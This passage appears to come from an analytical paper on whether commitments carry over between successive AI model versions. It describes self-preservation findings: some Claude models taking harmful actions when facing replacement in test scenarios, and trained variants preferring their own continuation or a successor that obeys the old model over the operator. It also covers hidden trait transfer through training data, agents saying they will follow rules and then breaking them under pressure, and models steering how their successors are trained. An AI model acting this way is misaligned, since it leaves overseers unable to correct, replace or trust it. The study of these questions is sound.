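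*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a follow-up, describes how a student model can pick up some of its teacher's manner as well as its preference. For example, a student whose teacher had a strong preference for cats might answer "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when asked about its favourite animal. The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and researchers also found it in two smaller open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B.

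The numbers do not encode the preference in a way that any reader could decipher. The student did not acquire it when Cloud and colleagues put the numbers in its prompt instead of training it on them. The effect also generally did not appear when the teacher and student were different kinds of model. For instance, numbers from GPT-4.1 nano did not give Qwen2.5-7B the teacher's favourite animal. The exception was GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which could pass preferences to each other and, according to OpenAI, had started from the same initial weights.

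Cloud and colleagues also offered a mathematical explanation. Suppose a teacher and a student start with identical weights, and the teacher's weights then move slightly, for example towards liking owls. Everything the teacher produces, including its lists of numbers, now depends on the moved weights. When the student learns to imitate any of those outputs, the easiest adjustment is to move its own weights in a similar direction. Cloud and colleagues proved that a small enough step of this training can't take the student further from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. The argument doesn't apply to a student with different starting weights, because that student can imitate the numbers by making quite different adjustments.

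They confirmed this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The student trained only on images of random noise, learning to copy some extra outputs of the teacher that had nothing to do with digits. It could then correctly identify more than half of a set of real digits, but only if it had started with the same weights as the teacher.

The 2026 follow-up attributes the effect in language models to researchers' use of LoRA (low-rank adaptation) to train the students. LoRA saves computation by leaving a model's original weights unchanged and training a small number of added ones. If the effect depends on LoRA, a developer that adjusts all of a successor's weights has less reason to worry about it. The follow-up concentrates on models with public weights because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so its diagnosis is less certain for the GPT models. The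 proof and the experiment with digits do not involve LoRA, so they show that the effect is possible without it, but not that it is large in the training of a modern language model.

Whether a developer reuses old weights therefore also affects what a new version can pick up from its training data. Suppose a developer starts the next version from the same pretrained weights as the previous one and trains it on computer code the previous one wrote. The new version might pick up a tendency to flatter, even though a filter that searched the code for flattery would find nothing to remove. If the developer starts from new random weights instead, only what the data visibly contains can probably pass. Of all the routes, this hidden transfer is the least like a group's way of keeping its commitments, because nobody decided to pass the tendency on and nobody can consult it.

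### What later versions read about earlier ones

Pretraining data includes a lot of internet text, and more and more of it is about AI models. A new version may learn from this text what its predecessors were like, which mistakes they made and what their developers asked of them. It can learn this even if the developer starts from random weights and doesn't deliberately train on older models' outputs.

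Mowshowitz argues that this makes Anthropic more committed to its constitution than it may realise. The document and discussions of it will be spread throughout future models' training data, and there is no clean way to filter them out quietly. If Anthropic changes the constitution, later versions of Claude and other companies' models will learn of it. Anthropic seems to want something like this, since it hopes that future models will look back on the constitution as an honest attempt to explain its reasons.

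The new version can use this record, unlike rankings or weights, and may be able to say what an earlier constitution required. The record is in some ways more durable than a club's minute book, which the new committee can lose or burn, but it is much less orderly. The new version will have read the official text alongside newspaper reports, jokes, complaints, invented conversations and mistaken summaries, with nothing to mark which are authoritative.

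Knowing about an old commitment does not bind anyone to it. A rival's model that has read the constitution knows as much about it as Claude does, but has no reason to follow it. Pettit said that new members of a group must regard its past words as what "we" maintain. Later versions of Claude can acquire something like this attitude from training in which they are addressed as Claude and asked to live up to the document. Pretraining on the text only gives them the information. Mowshowitz's point gives Anthropic a motive to be consistent, because its future models will find out if it revises the constitution. This is Pettit's argument from credibility, applied to models instead of voters.

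Earlier versions now contribute to this literature under their own names. After its retirement, Claude Opus 3 began writing a newsletter, and Anthropic planned to publish an essay weekly for at least three months. Staff review the essays but do not edit them, and they expect to veto content only rarely. Later models' training data may well include the essays. But Anthropic states that Opus 3 does not speak on its behalf, so a promise in one of them would have about the same standing as a promise in a former director's memoirs.

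### What developers keep of retired models

In most groups, former members eventually die, and their successors can no longer ask what they meant. A developer can avoid this by storing a retired version's weights. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of every model it uses significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons include the possibility that models have interests of their own. Another reason is safety, because in fictional test scenarios some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other way to object.

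When Anthropic retires a model, it also interviews the model about its development and use, and takes particular care to record any preferences the model has about future models. It keeps the transcripts and its own analysis with the model's weights, but does not commit to acting on what it records.

Anthropic has nevertheless acted on some requests. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its retirement, but asked for a standard interview procedure and more help for users who were attached to a particular model. Anthropic then drew up a procedure and published a page of advice for those users. It kept Opus 3 available to paying subscribers, and to others on request, and set up the newsletter after Opus 3 expressed an interest in sharing its reflections. The company describes these as experiments and does not promise the same to every model.

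Most versions get less. The November 2026 list shows that requests to a retired model fail. Customers get at least 60 days' notice, so on 23 November Anthropic marked Claude Opus 4.5 for retirement on 22 January 2027. Anthropic says it hopes to make past models available again at some point, but gives no date.

Critics disagree about how much these practices benefit the models. *Model weight preservation* welcomes them as a precedent, but argues that the case for storing weights as a direct benefit to models is weaker than it first appears. Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, objects to the present way of retiring models altogether. Writing for a research group called Anima Labs, Starlight reports that many older Claude models respond to the idea of their retirement with strong aversion, and that newer ones do this much less often. Starlight suspects that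 the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with Anthropic. Training is a simpler explanation, since Anthropic says it addresses the problem partly by training models to view such circumstances more positively. On either explanation, the newer models have not inherited their predecessors' strong aversion.

Stored weights are a better record than anything a court or committee has. Anthropic can load Opus 3 and ask it a new question, while a judge can't ask the justices of 1972 how they would apply their ruling to a new case. But Anthropic warns that what a model says in an interview can depend on the context and on how much it trusts the company. The next version also does not use the archived weights or interviews. If Opus 3 had asked that its successors never flatter anyone, Anthropic would have to record and preserve the request, but it could still train the next Claude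 to flatter users without breaking any rule about retired models.

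## Experiments on what persists between model versions

Suppose an experiment shows that one version of a model refuses to flatter its users and so does the next. This is *similar behaviour*, which could come from shared training data or from a specification that both versions learned. If the older version also says it hopes its successor will be honest, it has stated a *wish for continuity*. Neither finding shows that the older version's judgments *constrain* the newer one's. For that, the newer version would have to decide some cases differently because of what the older one had decided, as a judge does when she follows a precedent she dislikes. Constraint bears most directly on the guidance question of whether an old attitude still shapes new decisions.

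Researchers have compared behaviour across many releases, and one team has asked models what they would pass on to a successor and measured the answers. The closest tests of whether past decisions constrain later ones use past decisions that the researchers wrote themselves, so they don't show whether one version's judgments affect the next version's.

### Telling drift from noise

Researchers call a change in a model's behaviour *drift*. Even without drift, a model may answer the same question differently the second time. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, then repeated the test without changing anything. The overall score moved by about one point, but the verdict changed on 21.2 per cent of the prompts. Someone who tested two versions once each could easily mistake this much variation for drift.

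*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) recommends a *null test*, which compares two samples of answers from the same model. The difference should be close to zero, and its size shows how much apparent drift is only noise.

Kaplan also found that drift can stay hidden. He trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice and varied how much of it was harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Comparing two versions under only one setting can therefore miss a difference that appears under another.

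Even the same weights may behave differently from month to month. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that one part of a Claude model's bias halved between tests while another part stayed the same, although Anthropic says it never updates the weights behind an existing model name. Anthropic's servers also affect how a model runs, and customers cannot keep them constant.

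### Successive versions judging the same papers

Peer review allows a direct comparison of successive versions because they can judge the same work. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) reports an experiment in which twenty models reviewed 24 papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference that had not yet announced its decisions. Reviewers rate papers from 1 to 4, and Guo counted a 3 or a 4 as a vote to accept.

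| Reviewer | Votes to accept |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | 12% |
| Human reviewers | 31% |

Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5, the oldest and newest of these versions, could be compared on 22 papers. Opus 5.5 rejected 15 that Opus 4.6 had accepted and accepted none that it had rejected. Random variation between runs can't explain this, since only one paper's verdict changed when Guo ran either version again. On 183 randomly drawn papers, the gap between an earlier and a later Opus was 52 points. Google's Gemini models showed a similar fall in acceptance, while OpenAI's models were strict in every generation.

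The two Opus versions agreed much more about which papers were stronger. On another 57 papers, their rankings had a correlation of 0.73, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Two runs of the same version reached 0.87 or 0.94. So Opus 5.5 ranked the papers much as Opus 4.6 did, but applied a far higher standard.

Guo told both versions in their instructions that the conference accepts about 30 per cent of submissions, but Opus 4.6 accepted 92 per cent and Opus 5.5 still accepted 12 per cent. Two versions can therefore apply the same written standard very differently, which is a risk for any developer that relies on a specification to keep its models consistent.

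If the Opus lineage were a single agent, it would have changed its mind about 15 papers without learning anything new about them, much like Hedden's Fickle Frank. But the newer version may have learned more in training and so seen more in each paper. After Guo had both versions' reviews rewritten in neutral language, Opus 5.5's median review listed 27 weaknesses, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. GPT-6.1 Sol checked the criticisms of 30 papers against the papers themselves and found support for 83 per cent of Opus 5.5's criticisms and 87 per cent of Opus 4.6's.

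Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested whether differences in information explain such changes. They had older and newer versions of three open-weight models score the same research proposals. Switching versions would have replaced between 37 and 59 per cent of the proposals ranked in the top 30 per cent. For two of the three models, they then gave both versions the same facts about each proposal, but the gap between the two versions' scores hardly narrowed.

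They distinguish three ways a new judge can differ from an old one. It can raise or lower all its scores, rank the proposals differently, or stop telling them apart. Qwen 3.6 differed from Qwen 3.5 mainly in being more lenient, so newer versions are not always harsher. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93 per cent of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a different explanation for each. A simple adjustment can correct a judge that has become more lenient, but not one that ranks the proposals differently or no longer distinguishes them.

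### Comparisons on other tasks

Other comparisons also find large changes without a consistent direction. *The Moving Target* (2026) tested trustworthiness across 40 steps from one generation of an open chat model to the next. Scores changed by 8 percentage points on average, compared with roughly 2 expected by chance, and worsened in nearly half of the steps. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), Claude Sonnet's essay marks moved closer to those of human markers between versions 4 and 4.5, then further away in version 4.6.

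A trend within a lineage can reverse. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers, such as the name of a dance or a colour, and measured how unusual each model's choices were. Claude models' answers became more conventional from Claude 3 Haiku to Opus 4.5, then less conventional with Opus 5.

Some traits seem to last within one company's models. *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (2026) found that Anthropic's oldest model in the study scored lower on one measure of sycophancy than most other companies' newest models. At four companies, scores for undesirable traits fell in 26 of 30 comparisons between major generations, but smaller updates showed no pattern. Retraining could explain this difference, although some comparisons were between models of different sizes.

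Evidence about moral values is more limited. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that each provider's more capable models differed more from the average judgments of American adults. The study used few questions and few answers from each model, so it is only preliminary evidence that values shift between releases.

### Keeping the files and changing the model

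All these studies compare models that share no record of past judgments. Businesses often give a model such a record by combining it with files that describe its role, rules and memories. They call the combination an *agent* and expect it to stay the same when they replace the model.

Kang, Hsu and colleagues tested this expectation in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026). They write an agent as A = (M, Σ, P), where M is the model, Σ is the set of files describing the agent's character and memories, and P covers the task and its instructions. A transition replaces M and leaves Σ and P unchanged. The agent has drifted if its behaviour then changes more than it varies between repeated runs with the same model.

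Kang and colleagues gave three open-weight models files that described a careful office assistant and recorded three occasions on which it had refused to cut corners. The models then faced 96 workplace decisions in 12 regulated fields. In most of the decisions, someone pressed the model to break a rule, for example by claiming that the matter was urgent. The researchers used several versions of the files and ran each decision five times with each version, for a total of 5,760 runs.

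| Model | Said it would follow the rules | Followed them under pressure | Effect of the files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 100% | 97.1% | +5.8 points |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 94.5% | +1.2 points (not significant) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 100% | 93.8% | −0.2 points (not significant) |

Switching between Gemma and GLM or DeepSeek, in either direction, produced drift. The differences were only 2.5 and 3.3 points, but repeated runs of the same model differed by less than one point. Switching between GLM and DeepSeek produced no measurable drift.

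Kang and colleagues also measured a *say-do gap*, the share of runs in which an agent promised to follow the rules and then broke them. It ranged from 2.9 to 6.2 per cent. Every agent made the promise, so the gap equals the rate of rule-breaking, and asking an agent about its commitments would have revealed no drift. Telling the agent that its model had changed but its values had stayed the same made no significant difference.

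The files are more like a club's minute book than anything a model learns in training is. They improved Gemma's conduct, but Kang and colleagues removed the character description and the memories together, so we can't tell whether the past refusals had any effect of their own. The three models also come from different developers, so the study is better evidence about replacing an officer with an outsider than about succession within a lineage.

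The format of a record may also affect whether it survives a model upgrade. Kang and colleagues cite an experiment by Goyal and Ray in which memories stored in fixed fields survived reliably but compressed notes in ordinary language did not. With the notes, accuracy shifted by 9 to 13 points depending on which model replaced which.

Tanner (2026), in *Measuring What Persists*, kept the model fixed and varied the file. He studied an agent called Ada, which runs on a Claude Sonnet model and receives a long document about its values and voice. He asked it the same questions with and without the document and compared the openings of its answers, using the Jensen–Shannon distance:

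d(P, Q) = √(H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)), where M = ½(P + Q)

P and Q are the two sets of openings with their frequencies, and H is entropy, a measure of how varied a set is. The distance is zero if the sets are identical and about 0.83 if they share no openings. It reached this maximum when Tanner asked for an update on Ada's research, but was only 0.28 when he challenged Ada to prove that it had a persistent identity.

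Tanner first reported that Ada's character faded as conversations grew longer. But he had lengthened them by repeating the same passage, and when he used varied passages instead, the effect disappeared in conversations of up to 150,000 tokens (short pieces of text). His study shows that a document can shape what an agent says, but it doesn't test whether the document would have the same effect on the next Claude.

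In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) also kept the weights fixed but let each model rewrite its own system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation. The experiment comprised 54 runs across six models, each starting with an empty prompt. After every revision, the model left a note for the copy that would run under the new prompt. The two Claude models always decided to stop, usually after a few revisions. GPT-4o stopped in only one of its nine runs, and in another it was still revising after 100 rounds.

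Honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred in all six models' prompts, even after many revisions. Stroganov notes that this measures the prompts' content, not the models' behavior. When he compared GPT-4o's answers before and after 20 of its revisions, a blind judge showed no reliable preference. The experiment resembles a committee that keeps its members but repeatedly rewrites its rulebook, so the values may have lasted because the same model wrote every draft.

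### What models would pass on to a successor

A model's answers about its successor depend partly on what it takes "I" to mean. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five variants of each of five open-weight models. Each of a model's variants learned to identify with something different, either its weights, the current running process, its model family, its goal or its preferences. Each of the 25 variants was trained on 1,200 questions and answers about what it was and when it would cease to exist. The training answers expressed no wishes and recommended no actions.

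In the *retention scenario*, an operator preparing a second deployment lets the model choose three things to carry over. The options include its exact weights, stored memories, objectives and the archive of earlier versions in its series. Variants trained to identify with the model family almost never chose the archive, and none chose it more than 12 per cent of the time.

Hao and Ho then reworded the option as "the current model series (its archived checkpoints and planned successors)". The family variants included it in 78 to 99 per cent of answers, compared with 1 to 70 per cent for the original models. The large gains for family variants in the paper's main results match this second wording. The variants usually included the option when it covered the series' planned successors, but rarely when it covered only past versions.

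In one *successor scenario*, the model has built a more capable replacement in its own series and must choose how to train it. The replacement can see itself as the old model's continuation, as a separate individual that obeys the old model over the operator, or as a separate individual that follows the operator. Hao and Ho sampled each variant 192 times.

| Trained to identify with | Continuation | Obeys the old model first | Follows the operator |
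|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original models) | 4% | 0% | 96% |
| Weights | 11% | 4% | 85% |
| Running process | 10% | 4% | 86% |
| Model family | 48% | 8% | 43% |
| Goal | 44% | 10% | 46% |
| Preferences | 43% | 17% | 41% |

Hao and Ho describe choosing continuation as going against the operator's instruction. But the scenario leaves the decision to the model and does not specify what the operator would prefer.

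In another scenario, Hao and Ho asked each variant whether its successor should keep whatever the variant identified with. The family variants chose to keep their successor in the same model series in 94 per cent of answers, which Hao and Ho interpret as a preference for continuing themselves. For three of the five models, however, Hao and Ho also asked about the successor of an unrelated deployment. The family variants chose to keep that successor in its own series in 82, 61 and 97 per cent of answers, compared with 89, 89 and 100 per cent for their own successors. Much of their apparent concern for their own survival may therefore be a general view that successors should resemble their predecessors.

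In a different comparison, the family variants did prefer their own kind. When an operator proposed to shut the model down and give its work to a replacement, they agreed 74 per cent of the time if the replacement was an identical deployment and 28 per cent of the time if it came from an unrelated series. The original models slightly preferred the unrelated replacement.

These results support only limited inferences, because the models answered multiple-choice questions and none actually trained a successor. The options introduced ideas, such as "continuation", that a model might never have raised itself, and the change of wording in the retention scenario shows how much the phrasing matters. Some models also often refused to choose. The original gpt-oss-120b reached a decision in only 58 per cent of its answers about how to train its replacement, and the reported percentages exclude the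 rest.

The results still matter for Anthropic's interviews with retiring models. If 1,200 statements about identity can raise how often a model chooses continuation from 4 to 48 per cent, a model's stated wish to live on in its successors may reflect how its developer taught it to use the word "I". The wish also lacks content, since none of the options in the scenario about training a replacement specified a judgment or promise that the replacement should keep.

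### Whether past decisions constrain new ones

*How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing constraint. The researchers gave models a written policy, a borderline request for a refund or similar claim, and three past cases with their recorded decisions. In one request, a guest wanted a refund because the hot water in a rented flat ran out after ten minutes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved this request in three of six tries without past cases. It never approved the request when shown three weaker claims recorded as denied. When the researchers changed the recorded decisions to approvals and kept everything else the same, it approved the request every time.

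Across 65 requests, changing the recorded decisions from denials to approvals raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 39.1 percentage points. The effect was 28.2 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 11.0 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Yao and colleagues detected no such effect in Claude Opus 5.5, or in GPT-6.1 Sol on the same set of cases.

The facts of the past cases also mattered. DeepSeek's approval rates were:

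| Recorded decisions | Past cases with strong claims | Past cases with weak claims |
|---|---|---|
| All approved | 40.0% | 76.7% |
| None shown | 34.6% | 58.5% |
| All denied | 6.4% | 32.1% |

DeepSeek's answers appear to fit Horty's result model, which requires it to approve a request if the company approved a weaker claim and deny it if the company denied a stronger one. But the middle row shows much of the same pattern with no decisions to follow. A request probably looks better beside weak claims and worse beside strong ones, whatever the company decided about them.

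The recorded decisions still had an effect of their own, but this doesn't show that the models treated them as binding. The models were instructed to apply the written policy, so Opus 5.5 may have been right to disregard the record. It might have acted differently under a rule that made past decisions binding. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) found that newer models playing appeal judges almost always upheld a ruling when precedent required it. They were less consistent when precedent required them to reverse one, which suggests that some of their apparent obedience to precedent was a bias towards upholding rulings.

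Guo found that Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 disagree about many papers, so researchers could use these models to test whether an earlier version's verdicts constrain a later one. They could show Opus 5.5 its predecessor's actual verdicts, the same verdicts reversed, or none, and measure how much its own verdicts changed. In some runs, they could also attribute the verdicts to a rival company's model. If Opus 5.5 followed them just as closely, it would be treating its predecessor's record as ordinary advice.

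## Whether a model lineage or its developer holds the commitments

Even if Opus 5.5 did defer to Opus 4.6's verdicts, those verdicts might still belong to the Claude lineage or to Anthropic, which trained both versions.

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, Christian List (2021) compares group agents with AI systems, though he does not consider successive versions of a system. He suggests that we can think of a company as an AI system that runs on people instead of electronics. In his view, either kind of agent can answer for its actions if it can judge right and wrong and act on those judgments, has the information to do so, and controls its choices. He thinks that well-organised companies can meet these conditions and that future AI systems could too.

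List is concerned with harms for which nobody seems sufficiently responsible. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found the ferry company sloppy from top to bottom, but no one was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. List thinks that holding the company itself responsible might have closed this gap, and that AI systems will create similar ones. Where a system isn't fit to be held responsible, he suggests making its owners or operators pay for any harm it does, even if they were not at fault.

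List's examples are individual systems such as driverless cars and drones, and he does not consider what happens to their responsibilities when a new model replaces an old one. But he notes in a footnote that people *constitute* a group agent, whereas they usually only *cause* an AI system to be as it is. He compares a system's designers to parents, who do much to shape a child but are not part of the adult. Similarly, an old model version may influence a new one's training, but this alone doesn't make the two versions parts of one agent.

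### An assurance that the next version breaks

Suppose a bookkeeper lets a model tidy her computer. She asks whether it might delete something by mistake, and it says it will always ask before deleting a file. It does so for months, and she stops making backups. The developer then replaces this model (version 1) with version 2, which deletes a folder of receipts without asking.

Version 1 kept its word for as long as it was in service. If the assurance covered only its own conduct, nobody has broken a promise to the bookkeeper, although she has lost her receipts. If "I" meant the lineage, the lineage has broken its promise, and if version 1 was speaking for the developer, the developer has. The word "I" doesn't settle who made the promise, since Hao and Ho could train the same model to use "I" for its weights, its model family or its goal.

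An agent that keeps commitments while its parts change should have a record of them, a rule that makes the record bind later decisions, someone with the authority to revoke them, and a way for others to hold it to account. There are three candidates for this agent:

| | Lineage | Developer | Developer with its models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Specification, training data and stored weights, all kept by the developer | Its policies, contracts and minutes | The developer's record |
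| Binding rule | None of its own | Policies stand until the company changes them | The developer's rule |
| Authority to revoke | Nobody within the lineage | The board, or staff it authorises | The same people |
| Who answers for a breach | Nobody within the lineage | The company, which has assets and can be sued | The company |

### Treating the lineage as one agent

The case for the lineage rests on the connections between its versions. For Claude, these include a shared constitution and the part earlier models play in training later ones. Committees also pass on their practices partly by training new members. Separate weights don't rule out a single agent. Rovane (2014) argues that rational unity is "always a product of effort and will", and that it can exist within a group, a whole human life or only part of a life.

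In Claude's case, however, most of the effort comes from Anthropic's staff, who write the constitution and decide how to train each version. The versions don't deliberate together. When Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 disagreed about 15 conference papers, they had no procedure for settling Claude's view of the papers.

A lineage could try to bind its later versions. Version 1 might tell users that its successors will ask before deleting, then help to rank training answers and favour those that do so. Version 2 would then keep the assurance because version 1 had given it. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which covers catastrophic risks, lists among its concerns models that could manipulate how developers train their successors, and it recommends code review and monitoring to prevent this. Anthropic would have no objection if version 1's rankings followed the constitution, but then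 version 2 would be following the company's rule. The lineage would have a binding rule of its own only to the extent that it escaped the developer's control.

A model lineage is therefore more like the successive classes of a school than the successive committees of a club. Each class learns the school's rules, partly from older pupils, but the head teacher sets them. If one pupil tells the neighbours that pupils will always stay off their lawn, and next year's class walks across it, the neighbours will complain to the school. The pupils could become a group agent by setting up a council that keeps minutes and takes votes. Anthropic asks earlier Claude models to comment on its constitution, but this falls well short of such a council.

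A product with a memory would come closer if it stored version 1's assurance and showed it to version 2 with an instruction to honour old assurances. Version 2 would then have both a record and a rule. But the instruction would still come from the developer or a business using the model, and either could delete it without consulting any version.

### What a successor owes its predecessor

On the time-slice view, what version 2 should do depends on its situation when it finds the receipts. If it can see the assurance and knows that the bookkeeper has no backups, it has a good reason to ask before deleting the folder. A rival company's model with the same information would have the same reason. If version 2 has neither piece of information, deleting the folder may still be careless, but version 2 wouldn't be acting inconsistently with a past of its own.

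This view also avoids the question of which model is version 1's true successor, which is awkward when a developer keeps several versions in service or bases two new models on the same old one. A time-slice theorist can say how each model should treat the bookkeeper's files without answering it.

Diachronic norms would create a closer tie, but only if the versions were one agent. Carr's norm allows an agent to change its beliefs only in response to new evidence. Training can supply evidence, such as reports of files that models had wrongly deleted. But a developer can also change a model's behaviour just by rewarding different answers, which gives the model no evidence that its earlier view was wrong. If the lineage were a single believer, much ordinary retraining might therefore make it irrational. It seems more natural to call version 2 a different believer, especially if the developer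 trained it from random weights.

Podgorski's norms for reasoning apply more easily when a developer switches models in the middle of a task. Suppose version 1 has sorted half the receipts and left a note that one folder contains the only copies. Version 2 reads the note and carries on. The note connects the two halves of the work, so we could criticise the whole process if version 2 ignored it. But that connection gives version 2 no reason to honour everything else version 1 said once the task is finished.

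### The developer's commitment to pause

A developer is a more ordinary kind of group agent than a model lineage, and Anthropic's best-known commitment has outlasted many of its models. In September 2023 the company published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards as models became more dangerous. PC Gamer quotes a passage that "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company couldn't keep up with its own safety procedures. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped this requirement in February 2026.

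Anthropic's main reason was that the risk depends on what every developer does. It argued that if careful companies paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. In its announcement of the new policy, Anthropic (2026) added that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone.

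The company kept its existing safeguards and some conditional commitments to delay. For example, it will delay a highly capable model if it clearly leads its competitors and can't yet make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It may stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, defends it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He says that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast". He thinks rigid commitments can force a company into actions that turn out not to improve safety. He wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without a strong presumption that change is bad in itself. A time-slice theorist would say something similar about a company's past decisions.

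Critics put more weight on what Anthropic had led people to expect. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some no longer trust any AI lab's safety commitments. Williams and Freund worry in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also point out that Anthropic still largely assesses its own work.

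Williams and Freund nevertheless came to see the revision more favourably. They think it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep a commitment the company wouldn't follow. They also note that earlier versions had an escape clause, which Anthropic broadened in the second version. The clause let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a danger threshold without equivalent ones.

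Pettit's distinction between avowing and pledging an intention helps explain the disagreement, since only a pledge would rule out a change of mind. The policy's escape clause and the right to revise it suggest an avowal, but Anthropic had also called the policy a "public commitment", which sounds like a pledge. People make pledges so that others can rely on them, so the impression that Karnofsky concedes counts against Anthropic even if the text permitted the change.

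The commitment affected what Anthropic did. Karnofsky believes that without something like the old policy, the company would not have made its models as resistant to certain kinds of misuse. Anthropic also has a clear procedure for revoking such commitments. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with a separate trust. Anthropic lists three further revisions in April and May 2026, each with a marked-up comparison. Accountability is weaker, since critics could stop trusting the company but had no evident way to make it keep the old policy.

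The commitment stayed in force as Anthropic released one Claude model after another, until the company decided to end it. The change didn't depend on new leaders either. Karnofsky joined full-time only in January 2025, but he had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, is one of the founders. Anthropic therefore couldn't tell its critics that previous leaders had made the promise, as the party's newcomers could about the tax pledge.

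### Control after the founders leave

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public, sets out who will control the company as its people change. It describes two special shares that carry no right to profits. One gives the seven founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters, and the other lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect a majority of the board.

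Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders' share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of them in their holding company, while the trust's share has no expiry date. The founders' power depends on who they are, but the trust's power belongs to an office that new people can fill. Gilbert drew a similar contrast between a commitment to obey a particular ruler and a commitment to obey whoever meets a certain condition.

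The trust already relies on this. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the remaining trustees choose who fills a vacancy. Two of the four trustees in office in October had joined that year.

Anthropic gives different reasons for the founders' control and for the trust. In a Reuters story published by Ya Libnan, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), the company describes its founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". If so, it makes sense for their control to end when most of them have gone. The trust is supposed to contribute expertise and financial independence, which later trustees can also have. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the lawyers who designed the trust link it to the founders' belief that AI may soon become immensely powerful.

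Ordinary shareholders get little say, and *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) asks who could really refuse when Anthropic's mission conflicts with its commercial interests. The article recalls that OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He returned four days later, after an employee revolt and pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left. In Bratman's terms, the board's decision did not take hold. Similarly, a trust can have the power to appoint directors without being sure that staff and investors will accept the directors' decisions.

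The trust has no expiry date, but it is not necessarily permanent. According to a paper that Fortune (2026) described in June, a supermajority of investors could end it. A writer called loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found no such override in the company's certificate of incorporation and presumed it was in the trust agreement, which is not public. Both were describing the rules that applied before the public sale of shares.

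Even if the trust lasts, it preserves a way of choosing directors, not a particular safety policy. A later board could restore the commitment to pause or drop the remaining commitments to delay. The company's legal purpose, to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, gives the board some direction, but it is broad enough for both Karnofsky and his critics to appeal to.

### Counting models as members of the company

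The third candidate is the developer together with its models. In July 2025, participants in *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, a workshop held by the Institute for Ethics in AI at Oxford, discussed whether AI systems could be members of group agents. Pettit requires members to do little more than foresee that their actions help the group perform. A model that helps train its successor might meet this condition, if we can attribute such foresight to it.

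If models are members of the company, its commitments can survive the replacement of version 1 as they would survive the replacement of an employee. Models would also help to constitute the company, in List's sense, so a new version could change the company's judgments. If a developer had adopted its latest model's verdicts on research papers as the company's official view, switching from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5 would have reversed the company's opinion of many papers, although no director or employee had changed their mind.

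A model is currently a member with very few powers. Anthropic gives its employees a special class of shares with votes on certain limited matters, and its staff can report breaches of the safety policy. Neither the filing that describes the shares nor the policy gives Claude either right. Counting models as members of the developer therefore doesn't add a new record, rule or authority.

The bookkeeper can complain to the developer even if version 1 wasn't part of the company, just as a notice on a shop wall can commit the shop to giving refunds without being a member of staff. If the developer authorised version 1 to tell customers how its product would treat their files, and set no limit on how long the assurance would last, the developer has broken a promise to her. If it didn't authorise version 1 to do so, she may have no promise to enforce, but under the strict liability that List proposes,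 she could still claim compensation for the receipts.
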